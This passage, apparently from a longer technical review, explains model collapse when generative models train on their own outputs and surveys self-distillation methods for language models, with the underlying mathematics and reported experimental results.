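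## Recursive training and model collapse

When image generators learned tasks in sequence, each generator passed its errors on to the next. Errors can also pass between models without new tasks, when models train on text or pictures that earlier models produced. Models get steadily worse if each generation's outputs replace all the earlier data. Keeping the original data limits the damage, but synthetic data can still cancel much of the benefit of collecting more data. Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes counts as model collapse.

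### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, in the best-known experiment on model collapse. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on this artificial text and continued the process for nine generations, in five separate runs.

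They measured the models by their perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text had lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on artificial text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In another version, each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. Those models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real data may not explain the whole difference.

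Over successive generations, the models' output contained a growing share of text that was highly predictable to the first model, but also a growing share that the first model would never have produced. In one example, the first model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with other churches, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails.

The models generated text with beam search, which keeps the few most likely continuations at each step. This favors common phrasing, so some of the lost variety may come from beam search rather than repeated training. Every generation also received some outside information, because the opening blocks came from the real articles.

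Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, tested how selecting samples affects this training. They trained image models from scratch in each generation, mainly on photographs of faces and on handwritten digits. When they sampled without bias and used only synthetic images, both quality and variety declined. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the faces grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth. When they favoured typical samples, as developers often do to get better-looking pictures, the images stayed realistic but variety fell even faster, and the digit model eventually produced nearly identical images of each digit.

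Adding the same set of real images in every generation slowed the decline in quality and variety but did not stop it. Adding enough fresh real images in each generation prevented the decline, and the quality of the first model no longer affected the outcome.

### Why variety shrinks

The simplest case is a bell curve fitted repeatedly to its own samples. Each generation draws n samples from the current curve, which has variance σ², and fits a new curve to them. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. That mean is the point closest to the samples, so the distances come out slightly too small. On average, the squared distance from the true mean is σ², and the sample mean misses the true mean by σ²/n in squared distance. This gives

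E[new variance] = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n)

and after t generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. With 100 samples per generation, about 37 per cent remains after 100 generations and less than 1 per cent after 500.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The average variance over many runs then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any single run still goes to zero. This happens because gains and losses multiply, so a variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75 per cent of where it started. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. The table shows the approximate percentage of the original variance that remains, with 100 samples per generation.

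| Generations | Average, dividing by n | Median run, dividing by n | Average, dividing by n − 1 | Median run, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 13 | 100 | 36 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 0.004 | 100 | 0.6 |

The centre of the curve also drifts, because each generation's mean is slightly off and the next generation starts from it. With the corrected estimate, the expected squared error of the mean is tσ²/n, which grows without limit. With the uncorrected estimate, it levels off at σ², because the mean shifts less, on average, as the curve narrows.

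Favouring typical samples speeds up the loss of variance. In Alemohammad's version of this example, the program multiplies the variance by a factor λ, no greater than 1, before sampling in each generation. At λ = 0.9, only 35 per cent of the variance is left after ten generations, even with unlimited samples. This kind of selection adds no outside information, unlike filtering with a proof checker or an answer key.

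Rare cases disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of a text, and each generation produces 10,000 words using the word frequencies of the previous one. The word has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the first generation. If it doesn't appear, its frequency becomes zero, and it can't appear in any later generation. It has about an 84 per cent chance of disappearing by the tenth generation. For a word ten times as common, the chance is about 18 per cent, and a word a hundred times as common is almost certain to survive.

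The word's average frequency over many runs does not change, because it becomes more common in the runs where it survives. A real language model can also give some probability to words missing from its latest training text, especially if it learned them earlier. This slows the loss of words, but the model cannot learn from the artificial text how common the missing words should be.

### Replacing old data and adding to it

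In these examples, each generation's samples replace all the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that this replacement causes the collapse, and that models remain stable if synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data.

Estimating an average shows why. Let v be the expected squared error from one batch of real data. Under replacement, each new batch centres on the previous estimate and adds a fresh error of the same size, so after t generations the expected squared error is tv. Under accumulation, the new batch is only one of t batches in the pool, so its error moves the estimate by only 1/t as much. The squared error is then

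v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds π²/6 times v, or about 1.64v. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in linear regression, where the error that comes from noise in the data grows with the number of generations under replacement but stays within a factor of π²/6 under accumulation.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested accumulation in settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. For the bell curve, they proved that the expected variance under accumulation approaches

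σ² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

With 100 samples per generation, 98.4 per cent of the original variance remains under accumulation, whereas under replacement the variance disappears. The researchers also fine-tuned three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model on about 12,500 answers per generation. Over ten generations, the loss on real text rose under replacement but stayed stable under accumulation.

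Shumailov and colleagues had themselves tried accumulating all the data in bell-curve simulations, which appear in their supplementary material. The estimates became steadier over time, but the researchers stressed that some change was still inevitable.

Under full accumulation, the training set keeps growing, so each model takes more compute to train than the last. Kazdan and colleagues therefore also tested a fixed compute budget, in which all the data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. In five settings, including a language model trained from scratch on children's stories, the loss was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement. It usually levelled off, even though the share of real data in each sample kept falling. A bad model does limited harm because its outputs are only one batch in a growing pool.

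### Accumulation and replacement in sleep

The closest counterpart in sleep to accumulating data is the replay of old memories along with new ones, as in the sleeping mice. The number of replays in a night is limited, however many memories the brain holds, so the fixed budget is a better match than full accumulation. Waking life also adds new experience every day, much as Alemohammad's experiment added fresh images.

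The match is imperfect because the pool in these experiments keeps every original example unchanged, while replayed memories may have changed since the brain stored them.

Under replacement, each new model trains only on its predecessor's outputs. Sleep has no counterpart to this, because a brain keeps most of its connections overnight, still has records in the hippocampus, and gets new experience after waking.

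### Strong model collapse

Accumulation limits the error, but it doesn't make the synthetic data useful. In the averaging example, the error rises to 1.64v, while using only the first real batch would have kept it at v. If all t batches had been real, the error would have fallen to v/t.

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues argue that lost progress of this kind is itself a collapse. Their theory covers models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. They conclude that larger training sets eventually stop improving the model unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that simply changing the mixture does not generally help.

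A simple average again shows how a small share can matter. Suppose 1 per cent of the examples come from a synthetic source whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation. Taking the standard deviation as 1, the expected squared error of the overall average is about

1/n + 0.01²

With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.0002, twice what it would be with real data alone. With a million examples, it is 0.000101, about a hundred times what it would be with real data alone. Collecting more data hardly reduces the error further, because what remains comes from the synthetic source rather than from chance.

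This is consistent with the results on accumulation, which show that the error has an upper limit. Dohmatob and colleagues show that it can also have a lower one. The averaging example shows a single model that learns less than it could have, not a series of models that get worse. Reviews can blur this difference. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) define model collapse as performance that degrades over generations, and then say that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it.

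Kazdan and colleagues' own results partly support Dohmatob's concern. They fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 2 model on different mixtures of real and synthetic answers. With more than 1,024 real answers, adding synthetic ones almost always made the model worse. Some models trained only on real answers beat models trained on mixtures with ten times as many real answers. With 1,024 or fewer real answers, adding about a thousand synthetic ones helped. Developers usually filter synthetic data for quality, but Kazdan and colleagues only removed answers that were too long.

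### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse:

- The average loss on real data rises catastrophically.
- The loss rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
- The loss grows without limit over the generations.
- Variety shrinks towards zero.
- More data no longer helps as much as it would if the data were real.
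- Whole groups of real cases disappear or blur together.
- Rare cases disappear.
- Models begin to produce things that real data would never contain.

The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not another. When Alemohammad and colleagues added synthetic images to a fixed set of real faces, their measure of image error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the images had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulation had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

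Similar confusion can arise within one paper. Shumailov and colleagues describe collapse as the loss of rare cases, followed by convergence on something unlike the original data. For the bell curve, they also prove that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the drifting mean, not the shrinking variance. The unlimited growth also depends on whether the program divides by n or by n − 1, as the calculation above shows.

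Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions assume unrealistic practices. Nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and developers keep increasing the amount and quality of their data. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average loss. However, they do expect models to lose some rare cases, and they think synthetic data may change how much models gain from more data. Their forecast therefore leaves room for the effect Dohmatob describes, though they would not treat it as a catastrophe. (Schaeffer also worked on the Gerstgrasser and Kazdan papers, so these are not independent assessments.)

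They add that total collapse would take an extremely long time. In a model that copies word frequencies, the expected number of generations before only one word remains is proportional to the number of words sampled times the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

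This calculation is of little use for rare cases. A phrase expected to appear once in a sample has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the next generation, whether the sample has 10,000 words or a quadrillion. A larger sample protects more phrases, but some will always be rare enough to be lost. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that people may care more about how quickly rare information disappears than about total collapse.

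Someone who shares Dohmatob's concern could reply that developers collect more data to get better models, so it is a real problem if the extra data no longer help, even though the loss never rises. Defenders of Schaeffer's position can answer that developers filter their data and that the synthetic source may improve. The calculation with a 1 per cent synthetic share assumed that the source never improved.

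The argument about realistic practice applies mainly to training on web text. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of training may differ. Generative replay is one example, because it replaces the old data.

Researchers still have no agreed general definition of model collapse, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining it by the outcome of a single series of models, because nobody can afford to train many series of large models and average them. The bell curve example supports this argument, because dividing by n − 1 preserves the average variance while nearly every individual run collapses.

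### When a generator's outputs come back as examples

If a model could recognize its own outputs in its training data, it could ignore them. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, ICML 2026) studies what this ability makes possible. In the paper, "replay" means that a generator's earlier outputs return among its training examples, which is different from replay in sleep.

They describe training as a game. A language is an infinite set of valid strings, and an opponent secretly chooses one language from a known collection. The opponent reveals valid strings one at a time, and the generator produces a string of its own after each one. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid and new. In the version with replay, the opponent may also show the generator any of the generator's earlier outputs, including invalid ones.

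The effect of replay depends on what the generator has to guarantee. In the table, "yes" means that if some generator can handle a collection of that kind without replay, some generator can also handle it with replay. A collection is countable if its languages can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends.

| Guarantee | Finite collection | Countable collection | Any collection |
|---|---|---|---|
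| Success after a number of examples that is the same for every language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success after a number that may depend on the language | Yes | No | No |
| Eventual success, with a number that may also depend on the order of examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eventually choosing a language from the collection that contains only valid strings | No | No | No |

To meet the strongest of the first three guarantees, the generator repeats the first example it saw until it has seen enough different examples. The first example must be valid, so repeating it cannot feed anything invalid back to the generator.

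This doesn't work if the generator can't know in advance how many examples it needs. Suppose one possible language contains all the positive whole numbers, and each of the others contains the numbers from 1 to some limit, along with zero and all the negative numbers. Suppose also that seeing the numbers from 1 to 100 is enough for the generator to guarantee success on the first language. The opponent shows those numbers, then returns only the generator's own outputs.

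If the language is all the positive integers, the generator must keep producing new positive integers. But it could receive the same examples if the language were all the integers up to 100 and every larger number were one of its own mistakes returned as an example. It would then have to switch to zero or negative integers. It can't do both, so it can't guarantee success on both languages.

For countable collections of languages, Racca and colleagues found an algorithm that eventually succeeds. It avoids producing certain strings that distinguish one language from another, so if one of them later appears as an example, it must be real. They compare withholding these strings to filtering a model's outputs, and they compare ignoring examples that might be the generator's own outputs to watermarking and data cleaning.

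These comparisons are limited because the theory assumes that outputs return as exact copies and that the generator can identify everything it has produced. On the web, people edit and paraphrase generated text, and much of it comes from other models. The rules about what to avoid producing may also reduce variety, which developers want to protect. The failures, however, depend on an opponent who chooses the worst possible examples, which ordinary data collection does not do.

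### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, study learners that can't tell which examples are synthetic. Each round adds new data to the data from earlier rounds. A share α of the new data comes from the latest model, and the rest is real.

The ordinary method of estimating an average gives every example equal weight. If no more than half the new data are synthetic, the squared error falls roughly as 1/t over t rounds, as it would with real data alone. If the synthetic fraction α is above one half, the squared error falls roughly as 1/t^(2(1 − α)). Halving it then requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 4 when 75 per cent of the new data are synthetic, and by about 32 when 90 per cent are.

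The error still approaches zero as long as some real data keep arriving. This differs from Dohmatob's result because here the synthetic source improves along with the model. When the synthetic share is high enough, giving more weight to the first round, which was entirely real, works better than weighting every example equally.

Amin and colleagues prove that a classifier trained simply to minimize errors on its training data can stop improving when more than half the new labels are synthetic. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for every number above 0.5, but the first sample contained no numbers between 0.5 and 0.6, and the model set its cut-off at 0.6. If 60 per cent of the new labels come from the model, most of the labels between 0.5 and 0.6 will wrongly be "no". The cut-off with the fewest errors on these data is still 0.6, so retraining never corrects the mistake.

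They also describe methods that keep improving at any level of contamination, though these may take an impractical amount of computation. Unlike simple error minimization, such methods may use a record of earlier models. For example, a learner with a record of its old cut-off of 0.6 can infer that a "yes" at 0.55 is a real label, because its own model would have produced a "no". As in Racca's algorithm, the learner can identify real data by checking for labels its own model would not have produced.

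### How much human data is enough

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, calculate a ratio of human to synthetic data that is sufficient to keep a model close to a stable distribution. An earlier calculation measured closeness by the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities, which can be misleading when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over half of 100,000 words, and another spreads it evenly over the other half. The models share no words, but the straight-line distance between them is only about 0.006. Marchi and colleagues use a measure that gives such models the greatest possible distance, however many words there are.

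With this measure, their guarantee requires much more human data. If the model samples from its learned probabilities without adjusting them, the ratio of human to synthetic examples must be greater than one divided by the probability of the rarest outcome. If that probability is one in a million, the guarantee requires more than a million human examples for every synthetic one.

No developer could meet this condition for ordinary text. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a model trained on less human data could still avoid collapse. In Kazdan's experiments, average loss stayed stable as the share of real data fell, though average loss can hide the disappearance of very rare cases. The condition shows how hard it is to guarantee that rare cases survive, but it isn't a guide to what mixture developers should use.

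Whether a model collapses also depends on the source of its synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) studies groups of models that train on one another's outputs. It counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data. In the paper's theory, a student can train entirely on the outputs of a fixed teacher without collapsing, as long as the teacher learned from real data, but a model that trains only on its own outputs collapses. A student that learns from both the teacher and the self-trained model also collapses, because the self-trained model keeps drifting and the student keeps learning its errors.

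## Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions

In self-distillation, a model trains to match its own predictions, or those of another copy of itself, whereas the models in the experiments on model collapse trained on whole texts or pictures that earlier models had made. A few rounds of self-distillation can reduce overfitting, but many rounds erase what the model learned. Recent methods for language models give one copy extra information, such as a worked solution, and train the other copy to match the first copy's predictions. These methods can teach new facts and skills with less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, but they have made some models worse at difficult mathematics.

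### Why a few rounds help and many rounds erase

In the simplest version, a program trains a model on real examples, replaces their labels with the model's predictions, and trains a new model on the relabeled examples. It can repeat this any number of times. The program keeps every prediction and gets no new information about the task after the first round. Even so, researchers often found that the second model did better on new data than the first. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) explains why.

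Their explanation depends on regularization. Like the input noise in the discussion of dreams, a ridge regression penalty of size c shrinks the components of the predictions with the smallest eigenvalues most. Each round multiplies a component with eigenvalue d by

d / (d + c)

Without a penalty this factor is 1, and the new model is identical to the old one, just as the coin model stayed the same after training on unlimited flips of its own. With c = 1, a component with d = 9 keeps 90 per cent of its size in each round, and a component with d = 1 keeps 50 per cent.

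The table shows these two components, counting the original training as the first round. It assumes that both have size 1 in the labels, that the strong one is entirely real, and that the weak one is entirely noise.

| Rounds | Strong component | Weak component | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the labels) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
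| 50 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.99 |

Three rounds work best here, removing most of the noise and about a quarter of the signal. By the fiftieth round, almost none of either is left. The early gain depends on the weak component being noise. If it were a real detail, the second round would raise the error from 0.26 to 0.60.

Unlearning in a Hopfield network also helps and then erases, but it mainly reduces the strongest directions, while self-distillation shrinks the weakest ones fastest.

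After a single round, the strong component is never more than nine times the size of the weak one, however large the penalty, because nine is the ratio of their eigenvalues. Five rounds of self-distillation make it 19 times as large. Early stopping, meaning accepting a larger training error, has the same limit as a single round. Mobahi and colleagues compared early stopping with self-distillation on image classifiers by training new networks until they reached the same training loss as the self-distilled ones. The two kinds of network performed differently on new images.

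In their own version of the theory, the penalty changes from round to round. The program looks for the smoothest function whose average squared error stays within a fixed tolerance. The targets shrink each time but the tolerance does not, so the effective penalty grows. Eventually the targets are so small that predicting zero everywhere is within the tolerance, and the function becomes exactly zero. This can't happen before round

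(r − 1) / κ

where r is the typical size of the labels divided by the typical error allowed, and κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. If r is 100 and κ is 9, as in the example above, at least 11 rounds are safe. When Mobahi and colleagues fitted 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the curve first improved, then became too flat, and collapsed after the fourth fit.

The theory covers real neural networks only approximately, so the researchers also ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation on networks that classify small photographs. Accuracy on new images rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels went down, as the theory predicts. Earlier studies had stopped after one or two rounds and seen only the improvement.

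### Training a language model on its unfiltered samples

A language model can also improve by training on its own samples alone. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) fine-tunes a model on its own solutions to programming problems, without running the code, rejecting wrong answers or using a separate teacher. The share of problems in a coding benchmark that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved on the first attempt rose from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent, with most of the gain on the harder problems. The method also worked on models from two other families.

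The rule that unselected samples change nothing does not apply here, because the samples do not come from the model's unadjusted distribution. The sampling software changes the temperature, which makes likely words more or less dominant, and cuts off the least likely words. If the model gives a 1 per cent probability to a word that would break the code at each of 100 points in a program, it avoids all of them only 37 per cent of the time. If the cut-off removes those words, training on the samples makes the model less likely to write them.

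The selection therefore happens word by word, using the model's own probabilities. Like the sharpening described earlier, it helps only if unlikely words tend to be wrong. The programming problems are the only outside information. The method needs just one round of sampling and training, and its reported gains are not evidence of what many rounds would do. The image generators that favoured typical samples in every generation lost variety quickly.

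### A teacher with a demonstration

Self-distillation can teach a model something new if one copy has information that the other lacks. Language models can often follow an example in their prompt without any change to their parameters. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used this ability to turn a model into its own teacher. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, works as follows:

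1. The student copy receives a question x and writes a response y.
2. The teacher copy receives the same question along with a demonstration c, which is an expert's response to it. At each point in y, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next word.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Researchers call information like c privileged context, because only the teacher receives it. The method minimizes

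D(π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c)) = E[log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, c)]

where π(y|x) is the probability the student gives to its response and π(y|x, c) is the probability the teacher gives to the same response. The average is over responses the student writes. Training of this kind is on-policy, meaning that it uses samples from the model as it currently is. In effect, the student gets credit for a word if the demonstration makes that word more likely, and loses credit if the demonstration makes it less likely.

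Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by reversing the direction of the KL divergence at each word. The teacher's parameters were a running average of the student's, so the teacher slowly changed too. The outside information came from the demonstrations, and no filter removed bad responses. The student wrote new responses at every training step, so each step counts as one round.

The division of labour resembles the one in complementary learning systems theory, where the hippocampus holds the record of an event and teaches the neocortex. But here the student produces the material, and the teacher only corrects it.

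Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could learn facts too recent for its original training. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025 and generated questions and answers from them. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Strict scoring required every detail to be right. Indirect questions depended on a stated fact without asking about it, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

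| Method | Strict | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles themselves | 9 | 7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation fine-tuning | 89 | 98 |
| Looking up the right article each time | 91 | 100 |

The larger difference on indirect questions suggests that self-distillation did more than teach the model to repeat particular answers.

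They also taught one model three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, choosing software tools and answering medical questions. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on earlier skills dropped quickly once training on the next one began.

The method needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation was ahead by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven at 14 billion. Self-distillation also took about four times as long to train, because the student had to generate responses during training. Some students began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", though there was no text in their prompts, because they had learned from a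 teacher that was given one. Ignoring the first few words of each response during training mostly solved this.

### Why on-policy training may reduce forgetting

A model can usually learn a task in many ways, and some change it more than others. In one experiment in *RL's Razor* (2025), a network labelled pictures of digits, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. Suppose the network originally gives the even digits a total probability of 40 per cent for one such picture, including 1 per cent for zero. It could become fully accurate on that picture by dropping the odd digits and scaling up the even ones in proportion. Its KL divergence from the original network would be ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. If it instead learned from a demonstration to answer "zero" every time, the divergence would be ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats.

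Both solutions always give correct answers. A network that learns from its own samples tends towards the first, because training reinforces correct answers it already gives. A network that copies demonstrations has to learn whichever solution they show.

*RL's Razor* found that this distance, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot, whether it had learned by reinforcement learning or ordinary fine-tuning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the distance explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or about 27 per cent of the variation. It notes that the stronger result came mostly from synthetic tasks. Distance from the original model therefore helps predict forgetting in language models, but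 leaves much of it unexplained.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the same distance on the tool task. Without a demonstration, the model chose the right tool call for 42 per cent of requests. With one, it was always right, but the demonstration was a correct response to the same request. The more useful result is that the teacher was only 0.68 nats from the original model, while a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations was 1.26 nats away. Because the lower figure is for the teacher, it shows that the student had a nearby target, but not how far the trained student moved.

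One experiment tested whether a good teacher is enough without on-policy training. Students trained on a fixed set of responses that the teacher had written, either by copying the words or by matching the teacher's probabilities. Both methods did better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than having the teacher correct the student's own responses. One likely reason is that a student trained only on the teacher's responses never trains on recovering from its own mistakes.

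### When the teacher knows the solution

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to reasoning problems and called it on-policy self-distillation. The teacher receives a verified solution, and the student receives only the question. Thinking models seem well suited to this because they write long chains of reasoning, where they can check their work and change course before answering.

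Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that the method made thinking models worse. They trained five models on about 15,000 problems with full solutions and tested them on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. The table gives the average percentage correct over 16 attempts per problem.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
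| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 |

The last drop is small, but all five models lost accuracy, and the result held when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds.

They then changed the teacher to find out what was causing the harm. The smallest model's score rose from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent when it learned from the larger Qwen3-8B, which was given only the question. The score fell to 35.0 per cent when Qwen3-8B was also given the solution, and to 30.8 per cent when the small model was its own teacher and was given the solution. On-policy training was therefore not harmful in itself, since the score fell only when the teacher had the solution.

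This comparison also answers the objection that short training responses might teach a model to think too briefly. All the students trained on responses that stopped at 4,096 tokens, though they could write up to 38,912 in the test. The student of the uninformed teacher still improved.

The harm depended on how long the models could think. With a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the self-distilled models did about as well as the originals or better. With much longer limits, their advantage disappeared or reversed. Self-distillation had made the models quicker, but they gained less from extra time.

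### How privileged context discourages second thoughts

If a type of problem needs method A half the time and method B the other half, and nothing in the question shows which, a student can try A, notice that something is wrong, and switch to B. A teacher with the solution goes straight to the right method and has no reason to write "wait". If the student learns to be equally direct, it commits to one method and is right only half the time, because it does not have the solution in the test.

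Kaur and colleagues found signs of this in the scores for individual words. They compared how informed and uninformed teachers scored responses that a student had already written. The informed teacher gave low scores to words that signal a change of mind, even in a response that later reached the correct answer. In that response, it rated one "but" about 300,000 times less likely than the student had. The uninformed teacher tended to score such words favorably.

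They also counted forks, points where several continuations remain plausible. They took this idea from the work on simple self-distillation and defined a fork as a point where even the most likely next word has a probability below 25 per cent. In a thinking model's responses, about 8.3 per cent of positions were forks when the teacher had no extra information, and 3.5 per cent when it had the full solution. For a model without long reasoning, the figure stayed near 6 per cent. This could explain why self-distillation helps such models more reliably.

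The trained students changed in the same direction. The student of the larger informed teacher wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 3.9 before training and 3.8 with the uninformed teacher. But in the five self-taught models, words for backtracking fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens, which can hardly explain the whole loss of accuracy. Kaur and colleagues say they have not established the cause, and they think many important forks occur at ordinary words.

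*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers had four models solve problems without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own solutions. All four got worse on a 2024 mathematics competition, and the strongest fell from solving 15 of 30 problems to 9. The numbers are small, but the researchers deliberately removed the expressions of doubt, instead of noticing afterwards that they had become rarer.

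*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and warns that models trained this way may give wrong answers confidently.

When Kaur and colleagues gave the teacher less information, providing only the final answer, the students lost less accuracy at long limits but also gained less at short ones. Turning off the long reasoning during training also reduced the loss. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 59.0 per cent with reasoning turned back on for the test, practically the same as before training, compared with 53.2 per cent when reasoning stayed on throughout.

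### Why another group found gains

Behrouz and colleagues tested on-policy self-distillation on two of the same models, as a comparison for their own sleep framework. They used the same three competitions and also averaged 16 attempts per problem, but the models' scores went up.

| Model | Kaur: before | Kaur: after | Behrouz: before | Behrouz: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 39.9 |
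| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 63.0 |

The two groups started from similar scores, so a difference in testing probably doesn't explain the disagreement, but chance may explain part of it. With 90 problems and 16 attempts each, random variation in the answers could give the difference between two scores a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points. The 1.6-point gain for Qwen3-8B could therefore be luck, and its score on one of the competitions fell slightly. The losses of about 6 points in the other study are too large to be luck.

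The training also differed. Behrouz and colleagues list 100 steps of 32 examples for both ordinary fine-tuning and their own method, and they changed only a small set of added weights. If they trained the self-distilled models the same way, those models were trained on about 3,200 examples, while Kaur's were trained on a full pass through 15,000. Shorter, more restricted training leaves less room for a model's reasoning to change.

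The list of settings omits whether the training responses included long reasoning. That choice made a difference of almost six points for Qwen3-4B, so it may matter more than the number of steps. However, leaving the reasoning out in that experiment prevented a loss but did not produce a gain. The version of the method could also matter. Kaur and colleagues mention that its developers have since turned off the teacher's feedback on words that express deliberation, because training was otherwise unstable.

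The amount of information in the teacher's prompt may explain another apparent conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to train a thinking model from the OLMo family on medical questions, with demonstrations that contained no step-by-step reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 31.2 to 43.7 per cent, and its responses became only about 9 per cent shorter. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations reduced its accuracy to 23.5 per cent and shortened its responses by 29 per cent. A teacher given only the answer still has to produce the reasoning that leads to it, and the student can learn some of that reasoning. The subject was also different, and nobody has yet varied the subject and the amount of information separately.

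### Several tasks in a row

Self-distillation caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning in Shenfeld's experiments, but it may compare less favorably with reinforcement learning. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a reinforcement learning method that rewards whole answers with a form of self-distillation in which the teacher receives feedback. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order.

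The self-distilled model improved faster at first. After the mathematics stage, its score on competition problems had risen from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent, compared with 44.7 per cent for the model trained by reinforcement learning. By the end of the training sequence, that score had fallen to 34.4 per cent, and its tool-use score was 9.9 per cent, far below where it had started. The model trained by reinforcement learning finished above its starting point in every area.

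Rewarding whole answers gives a model little guidance about individual words, while self-distillation corrects every word. This speeds up learning when the corrections are good, but the model also learns the teacher's quirks. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers helped with tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format. It hurt performance in mathematics and science, where the reasoning is long and contains more errors and habits of style.

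A teacher that changes along with the student can make this worse. After each step, the program updates the teacher's parameters by

teacher ← (1 − α) · teacher + α · student

When α is 0, the teacher never changes, so it slowly becomes out of date. When α is large, the student's errors soon enter the teacher, which then passes them back to the student. In the mathematics training, the model scored 56.4 per cent with a frozen teacher but 34.4 per cent with α at 5 per cent. In the four-task sequence, the higher setting made the model's score fall to near zero after the third task.

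Wang and colleagues found that they could update the teacher safely by making larger, less frequent updates. Ten updates of 5 per cent replace about 40 per cent of the teacher. When they made that change all at once every ten steps, the student's target stayed fixed in between, and the score rose from 34.4 to 55.0 per cent.

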